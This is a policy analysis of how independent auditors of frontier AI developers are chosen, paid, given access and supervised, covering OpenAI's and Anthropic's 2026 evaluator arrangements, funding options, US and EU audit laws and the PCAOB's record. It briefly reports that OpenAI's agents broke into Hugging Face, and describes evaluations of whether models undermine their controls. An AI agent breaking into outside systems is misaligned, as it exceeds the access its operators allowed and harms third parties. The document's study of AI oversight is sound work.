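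Paying auditors for accuracy also partly answers Scholl's objection to random assignment. In the second year, auditors could earn more by measuring accurately, though this could not win them clients. AI auditors could compete in the same way if someone could grade their accuracy.

Checking an auditor's work is much harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where a technician could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. A second team can rerun an AI test and compare the scores, but it can't easily check a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate, because there is no pass mark. An AI auditor under pressure would probably choose a narrower question or gentler wording rather than invent a score, and rerunning the test would not reveal this.

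Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, many firms could take the same readings. In AI, only a handful of organisations can study whether a model would deceive its developer, and each uses its own methods. Choosing at random between two auditors would do little to protect independence. Random assignment could work sooner for routine tasks that more firms can do, such as rerunning a sample of a developer's tests or checking that the tested model is the one on sale.

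The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to undergo the audits, so a factory could not respond to a truthful report by refusing an audit the next year. The experiment therefore removed the auditors' financial dependence on the factories when they already had little reason to worry about access. It is good evidence that central payment and random assignment make auditors more honest, but it offers almost no evidence about auditors who need a company's permission to examine it.

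### OpenAI and its evaluators, August to December 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. CNBC reports that METR took no payment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers at first had only two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but the number of days is a matter of fact. Although OpenAI had no financial hold over the three researchers, it decided whether they could return to finish their investigation.

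There is no sign that the evaluators softened their conclusions, and they were frank about the weaknesses of their own work, including the unreliable AI agents they had used. But they could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training. A company can therefore limit what evaluators examine even when they report honestly.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Such access would have removed much of the company's control over what the evaluators saw.

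In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

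Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may well be breaking a confidentiality rule. Either way, the dismissals could weaken audits, because evaluators often learn from staff where to look, and staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will be more careful about what they volunteer.

The contracts with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, safeguards of the kind that advocates of auditing had asked for. Most of the criticism was about the limits on access.

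#### Scope

Apollo examines whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Under the terms described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

METR studies misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its answers). METR sets its own priorities within that run. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

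Transluce reviews the tests OpenAI uses to find out whether its models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' full written reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

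Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so independence matters less there than it does for the other three.

#### Staff

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out an expert it finds inconvenient. Enron had to persuade Andersen to keep Bass off its audit, whereas OpenAI could refuse approval itself.

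Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee would therefore have to reveal a safety concern to the company to discuss it with the auditor, and few are likely to try after October.

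Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

#### Redaction and publication

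OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones OpenAI has. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above OpenAI's managers will know what was removed. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

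Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce has taken no money, but its timetable could still put its independence at risk. It expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details. The six weeks started in early December, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the second visit. That is when an auditor would be most tempted to soften its wording, and Transluce's terms don't mention this risk.

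#### The dispute in December

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

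OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitoring systems, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) observes that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so the limit in dispute was unclear.

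Apollo's complaint is some evidence for the premise, because a timid auditor would not have criticised its host by name partway through an engagement. Chen's reply is also a sign of the risk in complaining, since Apollo was still negotiating with the people it had annoyed. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work protects readers from a falsely reassuring report, but it doesn't give them an answer about the models.

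### Anthropic's arrangements and the researchers' letter

Anthropic gives METR much more access than OpenAI gives any of its assessors. METR has ordinary contact with most Anthropic staff and can use the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Risks, incidents and practices across the company |
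| Contact with staff | Approved employees only | Approved researchers only | As with a colleague, with a few excluded topics |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Information in categories agreed in advance |
| What the assessor can tell the public about removals | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether it thinks they were justified |

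In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI unaided. This is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can publish alarming findings about its host. The evidence is imperfect because a report that a company's AI greatly speeds up research may please investors even if it worries safety researchers.

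Anthropic still decides which of its three tiers an evaluator belongs to. An evaluator that wants to move up therefore has a reason to be agreeable, and so does METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, because it could lose its place.

At Anthropic, funding is a bigger weakness in auditor independence than access. The company pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work, according to CNBC. Anthropic admitted that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funds. Accenture's position is close to Andersen's, since it assesses a client and also does other business with it. By coincidence, Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it separated before Enron collapsed.

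The requests in the letter that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed in September are one way to judge both companies. The signatories asked for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and several evaluation groups with the same access as the developer's safety staff. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

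Neither company had met the last request by early December. OpenAI gave four organisations different subjects and terms. Anthropic gave one organisation broad access and the others less. Several groups with equal access could do for AI what the technicians did in Gujarat. If METR and Apollo had seen the same evidence and METR described a problem too mildly, Apollo could contradict it, and METR would know that in advance. When each group works on its own subject, an overly mild finding can go unchallenged.

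METR faced a similar limit on what it could publish about four developers' most capable internal models. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information the public report could contain. Giving a second group equal access would help most with material like this, which no outside reader can check.

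### Who could pay instead

Almost everyone in this dispute dislikes letting developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move in either direction between auditors and developers. There are four main alternatives to letting developers choose and pay.

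| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | The developer can replace a strict auditor |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers together, by agreement | Developers can leave the fund or influence it |
| Levy | A public body | Developers, by law | It needs legislation and a competent public body |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, from premiums | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
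| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator and its donors | Donors | Donations can stop, and donors have interests too |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million a year by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that they did not grow too close to one company. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

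At the lower figure, four companies would contribute $40 million a year, about enough to cover salaries for the central estimate of 96 auditors. The formula needs adjusting, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own. A more serious problem is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. Pooling the money stops any one company from punishing an auditor by cutting its fee, but the companies could still agree to favor lenient auditors. Including representatives of civil society in the fund's management would help, if they had enough votes to influence its decisions.

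A levy would work like a pooled fund that companies can't leave. American national banks pay for their federal supervision this way, and Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, so bank supervision is a natural model. But in 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal form and so moved from one federal supervisor to another with a more lenient reputation. Both agencies were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so each had a reason to keep them. A levy on AI developers would protect auditors' independence only if developers couldn't choose which body collected it.

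Insurers have the best reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when an audit misses something. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a brewery's boiler explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler accidents were local and frequent enough for insurers to price, but Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI could cause harm on a scale that insurers would struggle to cover. They also accept that companies will seek cover only if the law makes them liable for the damage. An insurer would also have little interest in harms that nobody can sue for, such as the gradual effects of emotional dependence on chatbots.

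Philanthropy now pays for much of the work and has let METR refuse developers' money. But this funding depends on donors' continuing interest, and donors who made their fortunes in technology usually have ties to AI. The main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. That does not mean its grants come with conditions, but an auditor that takes foundation money may still be indirectly connected to a developer through its donors.

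Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would combine two of these sources by having companies and governments pool money for evaluators. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Governments could insist on a say in who receives the money, which would reduce the worry about industry controlling the fund alone.

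None of these arrangements would have changed what happened between Apollo and OpenAI, because their dispute was about access. Even if a fund chooses an auditor and pays it well, the developer can still show it only one part of one training run. Funding reform solves the problem Gujarat had, where companies chose and paid their own auditors, and it is worth having, particularly before big professional firms come to dominate the work.

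### Donors to the standard-setter

A body that writes standards and sells no audits avoids some of this pressure. AVERI doesn't plan to earn its income from audits, so no developer can respond to a harsh report by refusing to renew its contract. It still depends on AI companies in other ways. Staff of frontier developers are among its donors, five AI companies offered it free use of their models, and its pilot needed Google's cooperation.

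AVERI's other donors have interests too. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance and a standard for AI agents, and would benefit if audits became normal. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, and might prefer standards that suit them. AVERI says no donor gave more than half of its $7.5 million, so one could have given as much as $3.75 million. None of this shows that anyone has influenced AVERI's work, and it named its donors without any regulator asking it to. But a biased standard could be worse than a biased audit, because every auditor who uses the standard repeats the bias.

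A lenient independence standard might, for example, let a developer veto individual auditors without giving reasons, or bar auditors from publishing anything about internal models. Developers would have understandable arguments for both, and AVERI's donors among developers' staff might sincerely find those arguments persuasive without being pressured.

AVERI could help auditors stay independent by setting minimum terms for their work, which they can't easily do alone. When each evaluator negotiates separately, a developer can choose the one that accepts the weakest terms, and an evaluator that holds out may lose the work to a rival. Common terms from a body that isn't competing for the work would let all evaluators refuse the same conditions. The terms could require equal access for at least two groups, a right to speak privately with any willing employee, and agreement on the next engagement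 before the auditor writes up the current one. But evaluators would then have to turn down work that fell short, and in November Apollo and Transluce both signed agreements that they themselves described as less than what was needed or promised.

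## Who makes developers and auditors follow the standards

No rule required OpenAI to offer Apollo and Transluce better terms, and a better standard alone would not have changed that. AVERI can publish minimum terms for an audit, but a developer that ignores them breaks no law, and an auditor that ignores them loses no licence. The sixth premise is that someone else will enforce the standards.

### Pressure from buyers and insurers

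Contracts can enforce a standard without a law. In 2006 five payment card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council to write security rules for businesses that handle card data. The council approves outside assessors but does not assess shops itself. The card companies enforce the rules through their contracts with banks. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. The shop can also lose the ability to take cards, and with it much of its trade.

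This is close to the arrangement AVERI hopes for, but frontier AI has no equivalent of the card companies. The nearest candidates are the firms that supply chips and cloud computing, since no developer can train a model without them. They earn more when developers train more, and several of them own shares in developers, so they are unlikely to cut off a customer for refusing an audit. The card rules also show that a certificate can be weak evidence of security. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

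Ordinary customers have even less influence. In a Carnegie Endowment survey reported by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. People who want this can't get it by switching chatbots, because they can't see which developer tests more thoroughly. Large corporate customers could demand an audit in their contracts, but each would rather another customer bore the delay and expense of insisting.

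Governments are larger customers and could require audits of the AI they buy, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The US government already does something similar for cloud services. Companies that sell them to federal agencies normally need a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP, often from an accredited outside assessor that they pay. This has created a market for assessors without a general law on cloud security. But a purchasing rule covers only the product on sale, so an audit of the chatbot an agency buys might not cover the models its developer uses internally. A government can also waive the rule if it badly wants the best model.

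Insurers could refuse to cover developers that have not had an audit. Some American insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues want regulators to decide quickly, but don't say which way. If regulators refuse the exclusions, insurers will have to pay for AI losses and so have a reason to inspect the companies that cause them. If regulators allow the exclusions, companies will know that they lack cover, and a specialist insurer can demand an audit before selling it. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require any frontier developer they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks. Otherwise, the richest developers can do without insurance.

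The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on the companies' own promises. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a signatory that hires a weak evaluator risks embarrassment but not a fine. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it. In October he chose Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

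### What the laws and bills require

Legislators could compel developers directly. The table compares the main American and European measures with the accord. The figures for computing power are the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Against what | By whom | Who approves the auditor | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The act's safety rules, including the developer's own published framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Nobody | Yearly from January 2028 |
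| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | State law, using methods the verifier proposes | A designated independent verification organisation (IVO) | The state's Government Operations Agency | Agency criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody; it covers auditors | Standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity | Registered auditors | The state keeps a register | Signed September 2026 |
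| New York RAISE Act (law) | Large developers, at most once | – | An independent auditor | – | On first qualifying, by one account; act in force January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), lower tier | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Their own published framework | A competent third party | Nobody | Yearly, starting a year after enactment |
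| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | A licensed IVO | The Commerce Department | Reports at least every six months |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | The code's commitments; outsiders evaluate models, not the company | Qualified independent evaluators | Nobody in advance | EU can fine from August 2026 |
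| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | An "auditor or evaluator" | Nobody | Signed September 2026 |

Illinois became the first American state to require yearly audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the rules on safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor signs a report on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

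The Illinois law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely existed for frontier AI when legislators wrote the law. Whoever writes the standards auditors come to accept will therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. This is AVERI's best chance to influence a binding rule, because it needs to persuade auditors rather than legislators. The developers' industry body has the same chance and has already published reports it can offer them.

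Illinois is much weaker on the quality of audits. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Senate's text sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, which the developer can weaken at any time if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

The fines are also small, at most $1 million the first time a developer skips its audit and $3 million after that. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the first fine could exceed the price of a cheap AAL-1 audit but would be less than that of a thorough AAL-3 audit. Since the law sets no assurance level, a developer has little reason to buy more than an AAL-1 audit.

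AVERI was criticising American AI laws before Illinois acted. In April, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discussed the weaknesses of New York's RAISE Act and of SB 53, the 2025 California law that makes developers publish safety frameworks. It also discussed AVERI's case for examining whole organisations instead of single models. The Illinois law partly meets that demand, because auditors must look at internal controls and at whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Its scope is narrower than AVERI proposes. The law covers only risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it excludes the slow harm of emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover.

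California provides for approving auditors but does not require audits, which is almost the opposite of Illinois's approach. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 who qualifies as an IVO and when to suspend or remove one. The grounds it should consider for suspension or removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. The agency must also consider existing criteria from standards bodies, which is another opportunity for AVERI.

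SB 813 was weakened considerably before it became law. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. A California State Assembly analysis shows that a version with such a commission also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The enacted definition covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Fathom's original plan offered legal protection, but SB 813 only lets a court treat an audit as relevant evidence, which slightly strengthens a developer's defence in a lawsuit if it passed the audit.

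Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A register makes it easier to find auditors and, perhaps, to remove dishonest ones, but it doesn't create demand for audits. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, in November 2026, whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The new laws leave both questions open. If the experts favour both measures and legislators agree, California would have demand for audits, as Illinois does, and a way to approve auditors, which Illinois lacks.

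Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York's law requires a single independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says only that the law, like California's SB 53, does not require annual audits. Under either account, the law will not create steady demand for auditors.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and signing the code is the easiest way for a developer to show that it complies with the act. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their frontier models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation. The act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts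 to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Of these measures, the code has the strongest penalties behind it, but it asks for evaluations of models, not an audit of the company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the most complete attempt to combine compulsory audits with control of the auditors. It has two tiers. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, for which the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the frameworks and safety measures are good enough. Auditors in the lower tier would need only basic competence and no licence,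 as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out.

Unlike the assurance levels and AEF-1, the upper tier has a legal definition of "good enough". Safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two auditors who disagree about a filter at least have a shared test to apply, though it has no numerical threshold. The test may favour powerful models, since a model with enormous economic benefits could pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful model fail. An auditor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate either reliably.

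To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. It would also have to if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give an IVO a strong reason to be careful, but it could also lead to defensive auditing, in which the IVO recommends dozens of minor corrections so that it can later show it warned about whatever went wrong.

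Commerce could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. Of these measures, this is the closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it could make a lenient IVO fear being caught even if no accident had happened. The IVO would also send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. Both rules would address problems that evaluators had at OpenAI.

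Bogen of CDT, the digital rights group, asks what happens when evaluators find a problem. Under the bill, a developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to say whether that is adequate. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to make the changes, but it directs Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and an individual who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill leaves most remedies short of suspension to rules that Commerce has yet to write.

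A developer could owe ordinary fines of up to $1 million for each day it broke the audit rules. A full year of these fines could total $365 million, or about 22% of sales for the smallest company in the upper tier, which would have average yearly revenue of about $1.67 billion. The bill sets no fine for an IVO. It would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person could prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of that. This protection would remove the legal risk that may keep large firms out of the work, but it would also remove much of the threat of a lawsuit, so disciplining IVOs would depend almost entirely on licensing.

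A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to be covered, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would fall into neither tier. The upper tier's duty would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first IVO with room for a client. This avoids the queue that Europe's medical-device makers faced, but the duty would never begin if no organization qualified.

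Commerce may also struggle to run the scheme, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. An Under Secretary for AI Security would license the IVOs and have 180 days to write the rules for licensing them and for developers' frameworks. The bill sets no budget for this, and the fees it lets Commerce charge developers would cover only the cost of registering them.

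The bill may also displace the state laws, because it would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the word "new" exempts Illinois's law. Illinois had planned for a milder form of federal override, in which developers could comply with its law by meeting a federal law with audit rules at least as strict.

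None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast still described it as a bill and reported that OpenAI supported it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats, Trahan's party, will control the next House and could reintroduce it with stronger requirements.

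### Three ways to supervise the auditors

The laws draw on three proposals for who should control the auditors. AVERI wants a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and Fathom wants government to license IVOs. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services.

| Job | AVERI's auditor of auditors | Fathom's licensed IVOs | Regulatory markets |
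|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how safe is safe enough | Not settled | Government | Government |
| Writing audit methods | The non-profit, with final government approval | Each IVO | Each private regulator |
| Examining the developer | Accredited private auditors | An IVO the developer chooses | A private regulator the developer chooses |
| Making developers take part | Buyers, insurers or separate laws | Nobody; passing brings some legal protection | Government |
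| Withdrawing the auditor's licence | The non-profit | Government | Government |
| Punishing the developer | Separate laws | The IVO can refuse a certificate | The private regulator, and government |

The proposals differ most on who writes the methods. AVERI's design would hold every auditor to the same standard, so none could win clients with an easier one. In the other two, private bodies would compete partly by developing better methods, which may be wise while nobody knows the best way to audit a frontier developer. But the audit results would be hard to compare, and a developer could choose the method that suited it. AVERI's written standards would also matter less under these two proposals, because applicants could copy them into their plans or ignore them.

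The only penalty Fathom's IVOs can impose is withholding a certificate, and Scholl criticises Fathom for leaving out the lesser penalties that Hadfield and Clark would allow. A private regulator would be in a much stronger position if it could impose a moderate fine and its clients could not avoid regulation by leaving. Clients could still switch to a softer regulator in the middle of a dispute, unless government banned switching until the dispute was over.

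All three depend on a threat to remove auditors, which is hardest to carry out when there are few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. If only three IVOs existed and Commerce revoked one licence, that IVO's clients might have no legal way to keep operating. Regulators would therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, and the IVOs would know it. AVERI's overseer would have an advantage here because it could also fine auditors.

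The FRONTIER Act makes participation compulsory, as regulatory markets do, and uses licensing, as both of the other government schemes do. It lets each IVO propose its own methods, which the Commerce Department must approve. It does not create AVERI's non-profit, so government officials would do the inspecting.

### The PCAOB's record

Financial auditing has used a model like AVERI's for more than 20 years, with mixed results. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the auditor's files to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in their 2023 inspections and in 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%.

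An auditor can reach the right conclusion without enough evidence, so these numbers don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also chooses many audits for inspection because it suspects they are difficult. The numbers do show that a powerful overseer with two decades of practice has not made auditors reliable. But without the inspections, investors would not know how often auditors fall short, and nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for AI.

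There is better evidence that inspections improve audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms with auditors in countries that had long refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Companies in the countries that refused may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment.

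The PCAOB has been much better at finding bad audits than at punishing them. In 2019 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that the board's inspectors had found 808 seriously deficient audits by the four largest firms since the board began work. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff. Its fines later rose sharply, but an overseer of AI auditors could easily start out with the same weak enforcement, since its inspectors would come from the same small community as the auditors.

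That closeness went wrong at KPMG, one of the four. The firm hired staff from the PCAOB, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspections, and paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. An AI overseer would need the same cooling-off periods as the auditors it inspects, and should choose some of the audits it reviews at the last minute.

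Politics has been a greater threat to the PCAOB than its own mistakes. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and has replaced its chairman after each of the last three changes of president, the first time when Clayton chaired the SEC. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the measure after its parliamentarian ruled that a budget bill could not contain it. The SEC then cut the board's budget and its members' pay. The pay cut weakens one advantage Brundage saw in such a body, that it pays more than government does.

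Freedman of Fathom argued that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl replied that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not protected them from politics. The PCAOB's history supports Scholl. Being a non-profit didn't protect it, because the government gave it the power to make its standards binding and could take that power away. AVERI's overseer would depend on government approval in the same way. A levy fixed in law and long, staggered terms for board members would help, though Congress could repeal both.

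An overseer of AI audits would at least be cheap to run. The central estimate of demand in the section on auditors implies 48 audits a year, each taking 24 person-months. Inspecting a quarter of them, with a quarter of the original effort on each, would take 72 person-months a year, or six full-time inspectors. It would be harder to find six people who understand frontier AI and don't want to work for a developer or an auditor than to fund their salaries.

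### CDT's objections

CDT supports outside evaluation but warns that a badly designed system could serve the companies it is supposed to check. In a September 2026 paper, CDT listed capture, a "regulatory moat" and a narrow focus on catastrophe among the dangers. Its guidelines for policymakers add that compulsory assessments encourage companies to do the minimum.

Capture, in which companies gain control of the people or rules meant to check them, is a reasonable worry, since OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed similar ideas. California's law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies have knowledge needed to write a standard, but their engineers may share an interest in keeping the standard easy to meet. Competition gives some protection, as it does in MLPerf, where competitors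 inspect each other's results, but it gives less when every company involved would benefit from the same lenient rule.

Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants for an IVO licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent and whether there were enough of them. AI companies could still lobby the Commerce Department over the rules.

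The objection that audits would create a moat for large developers is weaker, at least on cost. Supporters claim, in material published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the spending thresholds spare smaller developers, and the arithmetic supports them. The smallest developer in the bill's lower tier would spend an average of $333 million a year on AI, and even a $1 million audit would add only 0.3% to that. A moat could still form in other ways. For example, if Commerce approved methods that assume a large internal safety department, a new developer would struggle to pass however little the audit cost.

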